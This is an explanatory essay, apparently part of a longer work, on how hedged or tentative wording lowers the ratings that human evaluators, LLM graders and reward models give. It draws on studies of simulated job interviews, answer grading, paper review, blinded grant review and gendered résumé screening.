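Evaluators do not always prefer the speaker who seems more competent. In *The power of powerless speech*, Fragale (2006) varied how closely people would have to work with a colleague, showed them a sample of the colleague's speech, and asked how much status the colleague deserved. They favoured the powerful speaker for independent work and the powerless one for work that required close cooperation. UNC Kenan-Flagler, Fragale's business school, attributes this to warmth, which can matter more than perceived competence. An interviewer hiring for a close-knit team might therefore forgive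 hedges that would count against someone applying to work alone.

However, tentative speakers do not always seem warmer. In the climate experiment, readers rated the assertive senators as slightly friendlier, more sensitive and warmer, and in the tuition experiment style made no significant difference to these ratings. Perhaps hedging sounds considerate in a suggestion to a colleague but unsure in a speech to the public.

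Job interviews contain some of each, because a candidate is both presenting a case and showing the interviewer what it would be like to work together. Experiments on hedging in interviews seem to be scarce, so the size of the penalty there is mostly a guess based on studies of courtrooms, speeches and written advice. Unlike the students listening to tapes, interviewers can also ask follow-up questions, so a candidate who says "I think it was the database" and then explains exactly how they checked may not be marked down for the "I think".

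## Do language models mark hedged answers down?

Language models usually give a hedged answer a lower mark than a plain answer with much the same content. Researchers have found this in simulated job interviews, in the marking of answers to factual questions and in reviews of scientific papers, and some models in use in 2026 still do it. The size of the penalty varies widely between models. Its cause is less certain, but the way companies train chatbots probably contributes.

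The penalty for hedging is in one respect easier to measure in a model than in a person. Someone who has heard a witness's testimony can't hear it for the first time again without the hedges, so Conley and colleagues had to play each tape to different students. A language model keeps nothing from earlier prompts unless someone supplies it, so a researcher can give the same model both versions of an answer and compare the marks. A model's penalty may also do more harm. If an employer has twenty interviewers, only some will mind hedging, but a single LLM grader that marks hedged answers down will do so for every applicant.

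### A simulated job interview

The most direct evidence on hiring comes from the experiment that Kharchenko and colleagues published in August 2025. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected 100 questions for software engineers from the websites Indeed, Kaggle and Turing.com. Some were technical, and others concerned matters such as teamwork and time management.
2. They prepared a good answer to each question, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write variants in different styles, and checked by hand that the hedged and plain versions gave the same information.
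3. For each simulated interview they drew ten questions at random. A model rated the answers from 1 to 5, one at a time, and gave a reason for each rating.
4. The model then received the ten answers along with its own ratings and reasons, and chose whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance.
5. They ran twenty interviews in each style with each of seven models, which makes 1,400 ratings of hedged answers and 1,400 of plain ones.

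All seven models rated the plain answers higher on average:

| Model | Hedged | Plain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (1.5B) | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |

Kharchenko and colleagues print Phi-4's plain average as 3.89, which is probably a misprint for 3.39, the figure used here. An average of 3.89 would make the gap 1.03, but they give the gap as 0.53 elsewhere, and only 0.53 fits their overall averages.

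Across all the models, hedged answers averaged 2.610 and plain answers 3.276, a gap of 0.666 points. The researchers' headline is that hedged answers receive ratings 25.6% lower, but the gap is 20.3% of the plain average, so hedged ratings were about 20% lower. The headline figure seems to come from the reverse comparison, since the gap is 25.5% of the hedged average, which makes plain ratings about 25% higher.

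Neither percentage means very much, because the scale starts at 1. If it ran from 0 to 4, every rating would drop by a point and the hedged answers would score 29% lower than the unhedged ones. It is safer to say that hedging lowered ratings by two-thirds of a point, or about a sixth of the scale's four-point range.

Llama 3.3 70B penalised hedging at least twice as heavily as any other model, and the average gap among the others was 0.56. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Command R+ is larger and had a gap of 0.60. It has 104 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. Kharchenko and colleagues call Command R+ the most equitable model, although three others had smaller gaps.

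### Decisions and reasons

Like the scores, the hiring decisions were worse for candidates who hedged. The models more often rejected them or advanced them only with reservations. Kharchenko and colleagues chart these decisions but don't give the percentages in the text. The decisions add little independent evidence, because each model's input included its own ratings when it decided.

The pass mark probably matters more than the exact size of the gap. An appendix mentions a threshold of 3.0 for advancing a candidate. Six of the seven models scored plain answers above 3 on average and hedged answers below 3, so a strict cut-off at 3.0 would pass the typical candidate who answers plainly and fail the typical one who hedges. Llama 3.1 8B averaged below 3 for both, so the same cut-off would reject both typical candidates, and the penalty would matter only to people who did better than average.

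The models' stated reasons are harder to interpret. The models cited a lack of detail almost as often for plain interviews as for hedged ones, but their comments on technical ability differed more. Llama 3.3 70B described 7 of 11 candidates in plain interviews as having at least a basic understanding of the subject, but only 2 of 11 in hedged interviews. It described 5 candidates in plain interviews as having deep or exceptional knowledge, and none in hedged interviews. OLMoE commented favorably on the technical knowledge of 5 candidates in plain interviews and 2 in hedged ones.

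If the paired answers are equal in content, which some of the published samples leave in doubt, these comments are more worrying than the ones about clarity. An employer might defend a lower mark for communication, but the hedges also changed the model's comments on the candidate's knowledge, so removing "verbal communication" from the score sheet would probably not remove the penalty. The experiment shows that the change of wording lowered the scores, but the model's explanations only suggest how, because they are not a reliable record of what produced its ratings.

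The individual examples in the paper are weaker evidence than the averages. DeepSeek gave a 2 to a candidate who, when asked about the next five years, hoped "to grow my skills and take on more responsibility". The researchers contrast this with a 4 for a confident answer to another question. Because the two answers differ in question as well as style, the comparison can't show that the hedge caused the lower score.

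### What the experiment leaves out

Kharchenko and colleagues list several limits themselves. They tested only software engineering interviews, and their models were smaller than many commercial ones. A real hiring system might use its own scoring method, or audio and video as well as text. Most of the variants seem to be machine-written. One passage describes the answers as human-generated, but according to the paper's description of its method, GPT-4o wrote the variants.

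The answers are also unusually short and dense with hedges. The three published samples of hedged answers contain about three hedges in fifty words, counting "I try to" as one, or 60 per thousand words. That is nearly three times the rate in Arnell's real interviews. Three samples are limited evidence, but the experiment clearly compares someone who hedges in every answer with someone who never hedges, and few real candidates are like either. The gap of 0.666 is therefore not the deduction for one hedge, and it is certainly not the gap between women and men, who differ by only a hedge or two per thousand words.

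The most important omission is the candidate's gender. The prompts contained a question and an answer but no name or sex, so the experiment estimates the penalty on the style, the *p* in *d* × *p*. Kharchenko and colleagues describe their method as a measure of demographic bias, but it can't show whether one group ends up with lower scores than another, or whether a model would deduct more from a woman's hedge than from a man's.

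The effect of wording on a model's scores sometimes depends on the candidate's gender. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a recruitment test that varied the wording of the job advertisement given to six models. When the advertisement used "agentic" language (words associated with assertiveness and independence), the models' recommendation scores for female candidates fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale, while scores for male candidates did not change significantly. This is a good reason to check for a gendered penalty for hedging, but it is not evidence of one, because the test did not examine the candidates' own language.

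Kharchenko and colleagues also checked whether their method would find a penalty for any language habit they tested. They used answers without articles such as "a" and "the", which speakers of Slavic languages and Korean often leave out in English. Four of the seven models treated these answers significantly differently from the originals, whereas all seven gave hedged answers lower scores. The researchers report only significance levels for the missing articles, so readers can't tell which habit hurts a candidate more. The result does suggest that the models are not simply reacting to any departure from standard written English.

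### Correct answers marked wrong

An interview answer has no agreed correct score, so one could argue that the hedged answers deserved lower scores. An earlier benchmark, EMBER, largely avoids this problem. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave LLM graders a factual question, a reference answer and a response, and asked only whether the response was correct. Since the grader can check the response against the reference answer, how sure the response sounds should have little effect on the grade.

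The researchers took 2,000 responses that people had already marked and used GPT-4o to add phrases of certainty ("I am confident") or uncertainty ("I'm not sure"). People then checked the results. They chose the phrases from those that language models use most often, in proportion to how often they occur. For correct responses originally written by GPT-4, the graders accepted these shares:

| Grader | Plain | With uncertainty |
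|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that tended to favour responses with added phrases, but this seems to be a mistake. Their main table gives it 86.5% for plain responses and 88.5% for uncertain ones, while combining their separate results for the two sets of questions gives 91.7% and 88.5%. The main table appears to have swapped GPT-4 Turbo's figures for correct and incorrect responses. With the figures corrected, all five graders accepted fewer correct responses when those responses sounded unsure.

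The same tendency made the graders look better on wrong responses. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong responses when they were plain and 88.6% when they were hedged. So the hedges made rejection more likely whether or not the response was right, rather than simply confusing the graders.

Phrases of certainty did not help either. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of correct responses that contained one, slightly fewer than it accepted of plain ones, and Llama 3 8B accepted 90.1%. Plain answers, which don't comment on how sure the writer is, usually did best, followed by those that expressed certainty and then those that expressed uncertainty. It is therefore a little misleading to say that graders prefer confident language.

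In another part of EMBER, the grader had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response without a reference answer. Llama 3 8B chose correctly 77.0% of the time when both were plain, but only 46.8% of the time when the correct one was hedged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, a much smaller drop than in the test with a reference answer. Llama 3 70B's drop was larger without the reference, at more than 16 points compared with 3. An employer therefore can't assume that a grader's results on one kind of task will hold for another.

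Lee and colleagues also asked Llama 3 70B to compare ordinary responses from a stronger and a weaker model, with no guarantee that exactly one was correct. It preferred the stronger model's responses 58.6% of the time. When they added phrases of uncertainty to those responses, that figure fell to 22.8%, so the hedges reversed the ranking.

Hedging hardly affected the human graders. Nine people marked 100 responses in one of the three styles, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain versions and 87.0% for the uncertain ones. They were checking a response against a reference answer, while the listeners who thought less of hesitant witnesses were rating how competent a person seemed, so the two findings are compatible. An interviewer's task is closer to the listeners', so a human interviewer may well mark hedged answers down somewhat, as the models do.

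Many of the phrases in EMBER also express more doubt than "I think" or "sort of". They include "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", followed by an answer. A grader that rejects such a response may be treating it as a refusal to commit. That is still an error when the task is to check the facts, but it is weaker evidence of how a grader would treat a candidate who says "I think it was the database".

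### Tests on newer models

The models in both experiments are now old. The best recent test used scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each. By their count, the hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six models then reviewed the papers and scored them from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated any score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

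| Model | Confident version | Hedged version | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models gave the hedged versions significantly lower scores. The gap averaged 0.40 points, or about 4% of the scale's range, compared with 17% in the interview experiment. The gap may be smaller because newer models are less sensitive to hedging, or because a paper also contains pages of results to judge, while a one-sentence interview answer contains little besides its wording. The two experiments therefore can't show whether models have improved.

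Small score gaps can still change many decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deducted an average of 0.41 points for hedging, yet about a fifth of the papers passed only in their confident version, because many of its scores were close to the pass mark of 4.5. Qwen3 VL deducted 0.31 points and almost never changed its decision, because it gave nearly every paper a high score.

The penalty would also be hard to notice in any one review. When the researchers gave a model the same paper ten times, its scores typically varied by more than the average penalty. Over hundreds of papers, the penalty would still lower the average score, because the random variation cancels out.

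Macharla Vasu and colleagues then tested hedges separately from boosters such as "clearly". When they added hedges to the confident versions and changed nothing else, all three models they tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) gave lower scores. Removing boosters from the confident versions made a significant difference only with Claude. Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered the scores, perhaps because a text that is both tentative and emphatic reads oddly.

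All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above them. Claude and Gemini scored the confident versions below the originals, and the other two models showed no significant difference. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that models reward confident rhetoric. As in EMBER, the penalty for sounding unsure is much more consistent than any reward for sounding sure. Some of the drop from the originals may come from the rewriting itself, since Gemini scored even the confident versions half a point lower.

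A model can agree closely with human reviewers and still favour confident wording. By the researchers' measure of alignment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original papers were closer to the human reviewers' scores than those reviewers' scores were to one another (0.882 against 0.835). Yet it favoured the confident version seven times as often as the hedged one, the most lopsided preference of the six models. A company that checks its grader only against past human scores could easily miss this preference, especially if the humans share it.

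The researchers also compared writing typical of native and non-native English speakers. None of the six models showed a significant preference. This is reassuring about vocabulary and sentence structure, but the rewrites added no grammatical errors, so the test doesn't show how errors affect scores.

Nobody seems to have run a similar test of interview answers on models this recent, and the commercial models in the review experiment already have successors. It is reasonable to expect a current hiring tool to mark down candidates who hedge, but that is an inference from scientific papers and older models.

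### Where the preference may come from

Companies train most chatbots partly on people's preferences, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

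This process could turn a slight human preference into a strong one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual training rule for a reward model, which is to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

−log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected))

Here *R* is the score and σ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the difference is 0, people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and if it is 2, they have an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. If hedged answers lose slightly more often than they win, the reward model can improve its predictions by deducting points for hedges, even when people rejected those answers for some other reason.

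*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) looked for this pattern in the data behind one public reward model. Phrases of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters were therefore only slightly less likely to choose texts with hedged phrases, and they did not generally prefer confident ones.

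The reward model reacted far more strongly than people did. When Zhou and colleagues gave it openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities, plain wording scored 4.03 on average, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of uncertainty −1.86. By the formula, the difference of 5.89 between plain and uncertain wording implies that people will prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time. In the actual data, people preferred uncertain texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the openings differed only in wording while the texts that people compared differed in many other ways. But the contrast suggests that training may magnify a small difference.

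*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes the same mechanism more generally. It analyzed training data for widely used reward models and found that some superficial features were noticeably more common in either the chosen or the rejected answers, so a reward model could learn to rely on them. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for hedging in particular.

The hedged texts may simply have been worse, although Zhou and colleagues call the raters' preference a bias against uncertainty. If the writers hedged because they didn't know the answer, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of the hedged texts. People do treat a hedge as information. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants saw only the opening words of a reply to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on about 90% of the plain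 openings and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was uncertain.

Controlled tests of reward models don't have this difficulty. Leng and colleagues attached a confidence rating of 0 to 3 to one copy of an answer and a rating of 7 to 10 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher rating, even if the answer was bad. However, the test used numerical ratings rather than hedged language.

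*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. Every model scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, although a hedged mistake is surely better than a confident one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

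Some expressions of uncertainty can raise the score a reward model gives an answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists several ways a rewrite can raise the score without improving the answer's substance. These include more definitive wording, but also precise ranges or caveats, which make the answer look carefully calibrated. The same kind of model that penalises "sort of slow" might therefore reward a candidate who says "between five and seven seconds". Interview experiments that test only vague hedges would miss this effect.

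There is also fairly good evidence that the reward models used in RLHF affect how sure a chatbot sounds. Zhou and colleagues found that older GPT and Llama models used more phrases of uncertainty than of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse after it. When Leng and colleagues corrected a reward model to favour low confidence ratings on bad answers, chatbots trained with it gave confidence ratings that matched their accuracy more closely.

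None of these experiments shows that RLHF makes a chatbot mark down *other people's* hedges. Writing confidently and penalising a tentative job candidate are different behaviours, and a model could learn one without the other. Kharchenko and colleagues attribute the penalty to training practices, and think it probably reflects discriminatory patterns in the training data. They base this on finding the penalty in all seven models, but they did not test the cause.

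The penalty could also come from an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. That writing presumably includes plenty of advice to sound confident in interviews and many descriptions of hesitant people as incompetent. A model could learn to associate hesitancy with incompetence before anyone rated its answers. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same pairs of interview answers to a model before and after RLHF. If the gap already existed before RLHF, better preference data alone would be unlikely to remove it.

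## Does hiding a person's name and gender remove the gap?

Hiding names and gender can stop an evaluator from treating the same words differently when a woman uses them, but the evaluator can still react to the words themselves. If women hedge more than men and every hedge lowers the score, the gap of *d* × *p* remains even when nobody knows who wrote what.

In the earlier example, women use two more hedges per interview than men. If the evaluator had been deducting more for a woman's hedge than for a man's, anonymity would shrink the gap from 0.42 points to 0.2. If the evaluator had been lenient with women, anonymity would turn their lead of 0.02 points into a deficit of 0.2. Whether blinding helps therefore depends on how evaluators judged hedges when they knew the speaker's gender, and experiments on human listeners have produced conflicting results on that.

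### Anonymous proposals at the Gates Foundation

The best-known evidence that a gap can remain when applicants are anonymous comes from research funding. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied a Gates Foundation programme that gave $100,000 grants for new ideas in global health. They analysed 6,794 proposals that researchers at American universities and non-profits submitted between 2008 and 2017. About a third of the applicants were women, judging by their first names.

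The reviewers saw the proposals but not who had written them. They came from many fields, so they were probably less likely than specialists to recognise an applicant's work. They scored the proposals without discussing them with one another. Each reviewer read more than a hundred proposals per round on average. In each round, a reviewer could rate one proposal "gold" and up to five others "silver". The rest received no rating, so a reviewer who hated a proposal had the same effect as one who was indifferent to it.

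Women were about 15% less likely than men to receive a silver rating from a reviewer and 20% less likely to receive a gold. Because high ratings were rare, the absolute differences were small. The overall rates imply about 52 silver and 12 gold ratings per thousand reviews for men, compared with about 44 and 9 for women. These differences could still matter, because only about 9% of proposals won a grant and strong support from a single reviewer could greatly improve a proposal's chances.

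Kolev and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the gap. The women had shorter careers and fewer publications. They were also less likely to apply again after a rejection, and repeat applicants scored higher. Some topics were more popular with reviewers than others. These factors explained little of the gap, and the wording of the title and description explained most of it.

### Broad and narrow words

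The researchers called a word "broad" if it appeared at similar rates in proposals on every topic, and "narrow" if it appeared much more often in some topics than in others. "Control", "detection", "bacteria" and "therapy" were broad. "Community", "oral", "contraceptive" and "brain" were narrow. These labels don't always match the everyday meanings of "broad" and "narrow". For example, "health" was narrow in this collection.

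Women used about 1.4% fewer broad words than men and 2.4% more narrow ones, after the researchers accounted for topic, publication record and the general features of the text. The average title and description contained eleven of the frequent words the researchers tracked, so the differences amount to well under one word per proposal.

To find out whether reviewers cared about such words, the researchers took the 500 with the most influence on scores and used them to predict how well each proposal would do. They worked out the effect of each word from the men's proposals alone. This was a sensible precaution. If they had included the women's proposals, a word could have looked harmful merely because women used it and women scored lower for some other reason. They then compared men and women whose wording predicted similar scores:

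| What the comparison accounts for | How much lower women's odds of a higher rating were |
|---|---|
| Funding round and reviewer | 15% |
| The same, plus topic and publication record | 13% |
| Round, reviewer, general features of the text and broad words | 11% |
| Round, reviewer, general features of the text and narrow words | 7% |
| Round, reviewer, general features of the text and both kinds of word | 5% |
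| All of the above | 3% |

General features such as length, grammar and reading level made almost no difference on their own. Narrow words mattered more than broad ones. Kolev and colleagues conclude that word choice accounts for over half of the gap, which is, if anything, a cautious summary of the result.

The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but it may not have been zero. The 95% confidence interval around the last figure in the table runs from odds about 14% lower for women to odds about 11% higher. A revised version of the paper, from October 2019, says the gap was "fully mediated" by wording, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

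A larger uncertainty is whether the words reflect style at all. Someone who proposes a study of contraceptives has to write "contraceptive", however confident they are. Kolev and colleagues compared proposals within the same broad topic, such as malaria or HIV, and report in the revision that finer categories gave the same result. But two malaria proposals can differ in the research they plan as well as in how they describe it. Kolev and colleagues seem to concede this in the revision, where they add "the details of applicants' research approaches" to writing style and word choice as possible drivers of the gap. If reviewers were responding to the plan itself, advice to use broader words would not help much.

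### Breadth is not hedging

This study did not measure whether women lose out by sounding less sure, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. How broad a claim is does not determine whether it is hedged. "Oral contraceptives reduce transmission" is narrow and has no hedge, while "This tool might perhaps detect bacteria" is broad and has two. The researchers also removed pronouns and linking words before the analysis, so they could not have counted a phrase like "I think" as a hedge.

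Citing earlier research, the October revision suggests that women write more cautiously because they are less confident, and that in science this caution takes the form of narrower claims. This is plausible, but the study did not measure the applicants' confidence, and a narrow claim can also come from someone who knows exactly what they intend to do.

The study still shows that the mechanism can work. Two groups differed slightly in word choice, evaluators preferred the words that one group used more, and a gap appeared even though the evaluators didn't know who belonged to which group. But the result is about words like "community" and "bacteria", so we can't use it to estimate *d* or *p* for hedging.

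The reviewers' own sex seems to have mattered too. The gap came from the male reviewers, while female reviewers showed no significant preference for either sex. After the researchers accounted for wording, the female reviewers favoured women's proposals. They didn't know who had written the proposals, so something else in the text presumably appealed to these reviewers. However, only about 20 of the 132 reviewers were women, so a few individuals' tastes could have produced this result.

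### Did the favoured wording predict better research?

Reviewers would be right to reward broad wording if it were a sign of a better idea, so Kolev and colleagues looked at what applicants achieved afterwards, including publications and grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The wording that won higher scores did not generally predict better results. Among 500 funded applicants, those whose broad words predicted higher scores later published fewer articles in top journals and won fewer NIH grants. Applicants whose proposals were one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 12% fewer of these articles and about 20% fewer of these grants.

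Kolev and colleagues suggest that reviewers were too ready to believe broad claims. But looking only at winners can be misleading. If a proposal can win through either a strong idea or wording that reviewers like, a winner with unpopular wording probably had an unusually strong idea. Among winners, popular wording will then go with weaker ideas, even if wording and strength of idea are unrelated among all applicants.

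The researchers also examined a larger group of 1,163 applicants who had received at least one high rating, some of whom were not funded. The favoured words again did not predict more publications, and applicants who used broad words still tended to receive fewer NIH grants. This group was also selected by score, so the same problem remains, though it is probably less severe. It is safest to conclude only that the study found no sign that the favoured words were useful, which is a weaker claim than that they were a bad sign.

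Applicants who wrote their proposals at a higher reading level did not get higher scores, but they later published more, including in top journals. The writing may therefore contain useful information about an applicant's prospects that reviewers overlook.

The later results also do not prove that reviewers held women to a higher standard. If reviewers had done so, funded women should have outperformed funded men. The two groups did about equally well on most measures, with only weak evidence that the women won more NIH grants. Among highly rated applicants who were not funded, women later published less in top journals than men. Kolev and colleagues conclude that a grant made more difference to a woman's career, but the foundation did not award its grants at random, so the applicants it turned down may have differed in other ways.

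### When blinding helps, and what else can cause a gap

Anonymity can still help. Kolev and colleagues present their work as a complement to a 2000 study by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, which found that blind auditions significantly reduced the disadvantage of female musicians in symphony orchestras. A screen hides almost everything about a violinist except the playing, which is what the orchestra wants to judge. An anonymous proposal or interview transcript still shows how the person writes or speaks, and an employer may not want to judge that.

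The Gates programme had no unblinded version running alongside it, so the study shows that a gap remained under anonymity, but not how large the gap would have been if reviewers had known the applicants' names. Blinding might have removed a lot of bias and left a 15% gap, or it might have made no difference.

A gap that remains under blind review may have causes other than wording. *Does double-blind peer review effectively correct for gender disparities in research funding?* examined more than 2,000 applications to the Villum Experiment, a Danish foundation's scheme in which reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and still found small gender differences. The researchers thought the likely causes were that men and women work in different disciplines and that few of the applicants were highly experienced women, which hiding names doesn't change.

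Experience and topic explained little of the gap at the Gates Foundation, so the two studies suggest different causes. They needn't contradict each other, because the Gates applicants in the analysis all worked on related problems in the life sciences, which leaves less room for differences between disciplines. A gap in anonymous scores gives an employer reason to investigate the wording, but it doesn't prove that the wording is responsible, because women and men who apply for the same job may differ in how long they have worked or which part of the field they trained in.

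### When software reads anonymous text

Kharchenko and colleagues measured the penalty in language models using prompts that included no names or sexes. An employer who strips names from transcripts before giving them to such a model would therefore not change the penalty.

Real transcripts show a similar problem between countries. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared the scores that language models gave to 100 job interviews from Britain and 100 from India. The Indian transcripts scored lower even when they were anonymous, and the difference was linked to features such as sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect, so hiding the names would have achieved little. But the British and Indian candidates gave different answers, so some of the gap may have come from what they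 said, and only a matched-pair test could separate the effect of content from the effect of phrasing.

Text can also reveal a person's gender after someone has tried to hide it. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes *Automating inequality?*, a study published that November in the journal *PNAS*. The researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and randomly assigned a gender to each applicant. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time.

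Assuming the same bell curves as before and the average difference in hedging that Leaper and Robnett found, even the best cut-off would identify a speaker's sex from hedging alone only about 53% of the time. A classifier that is right 81% of the time must be combining many clues or using much stronger ones.

The clues also came from the models, which wrote the résumés, so the 81% measures how differently they describe an imaginary woman and an imaginary man. An applicant who asks a chatbot to write a résumé could get such a description without noticing, if the chatbot is given or infers their gender. An employer who later deleted the name would leave those clues in place. Bot Mutiny reports that giving the models more specific details about education and experience reduced some of these differences, presumably because the models then had less to invent.

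Finding gender is a classifier's only task, so its success doesn't show that a screening model uses the same clues. The screener may ignore most of them. To show that anonymous résumés still lead to unequal treatment, researchers need to compare the scores a screener gives them.

### An average of zero

The same experiment shows that an overall average can hide gaps within occupations. Women tended to get lower screening scores in occupations where most workers are men, and men in occupations where most are women. These effects cancelled out, so the difference between women's and men's scores across all occupations was close to zero.

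In SMC España's collection of expert reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, puts the difference in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. The models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month less on a salary of $5,000. Carrasco Farré notes that this salary difference is far smaller than the real pay gap, but that software could apply it to thousands or millions of applications.

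An average also depends on which jobs the researchers include. A study of engineers and mechanics could find a clear penalty for women, while one that also included nurses and childcare workers could find none on average because the model favoured women for those jobs. Women applying to be mechanics would still face the penalty. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), which appears to summarise an earlier stage of the same project, reported that the models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations, and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications.

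Hedging could follow the same pattern. In the emails that Palomares studied, women were more tentative about changing a tyre and men about buying make-up. If interviews work the same way, a penalty for hedging would lower women's scores in some occupations and men's in others. An employer who averaged across every vacancy might then find no gap.

Carrasco Farré reports that telling the models to be neutral made little difference, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. The results varied between models, and between applications that stated the candidate's gender and those that only implied it with a name. The experiment was in English, used the American labour market as its reference and did not follow real applicants, so an employer can't use these figures to work out how large the gap is in its own system.

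### Dialect as a comparison

Dialect can affect how a speaker is judged even when nobody mentions the speaker's group. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked the models about the people who had written them. The texts did not state anyone's race, but the models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. These models are now old, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as a guide to current ones. Dialect is also a much stronger sign of group membership than hedging is, and a penalty for it falls far more heavily on one group. A written transcript removes accent but keeps dialect and hedges such as "I think".

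## Do people who hedge get worse help from AI assistants?

The wording of a request to a chatbot can change the reply, even though nobody is grading the person who asks. People who hedge when they ask for a letter tend to get a slightly plainer one, which may be no worse. The effect on medical advice is more worrying, because some models advise a patient differently when the same message sounds less sure, and more of that advice is wrong.

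### Two ways to ask for an email

Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications or cover letters, and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two registers, or styles of speech. The softer one had more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and words like "we" and "our", all of which linguists associate with women. The direct one had fewer hedges and tag questions, "I" in place of "we", and neutral adjectives. The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small version of Llama 3.

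Replies to the softer register were generally easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's replies, which the researchers examined most closely, were also less formal when the register was softer. On a formality scale that rises as a text uses more nouns and fewer verbs, its emails scored 60.2 for the softer register and 63.1 for the direct one, and its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7.

These differences are small. When the researchers repeated the experiment with names added, GPT-4's job applications in the softer condition suited a reader with about 13.3 years of schooling, compared with 13.7 in the direct condition. For emails, the figures were 9.6 and 9.9 years.

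The results also depend on the model and the measure. Van Koevering and Field say that the softer register produced shorter replies, but this was clear only for GPT-4's emails. That difference was no longer significant in the repeat. Mistral's emails differed on several measures, but its job applications hardly differed. The effects were weakest for resignation letters, though with only 27 requests the study could easily have missed a real difference.

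### Is a plainer letter a worse letter?

The replies to the softer register took four months' less schooling to read. Van Koevering and Field fear that simpler documents could make women seem less competent at work, but few managers would object to so small a difference in an email, and the easier email may be the better one. The replies to the softer register were no less polite. They also scored slightly higher on a measure of confident wording for all three kinds of document, although none of these differences was significant.

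There is some evidence of harm. Hedges in the request tended to reappear in the reply. GPT-4's job applications averaged 1.06 hedges in the softer condition and 0.85 in the direct one. Both people and language models tend to rate hedged writing lower, so a hedged request could hurt an applicant's chances with an employer. But the difference was about one extra hedge in every five applications, compared with one in every two emails.

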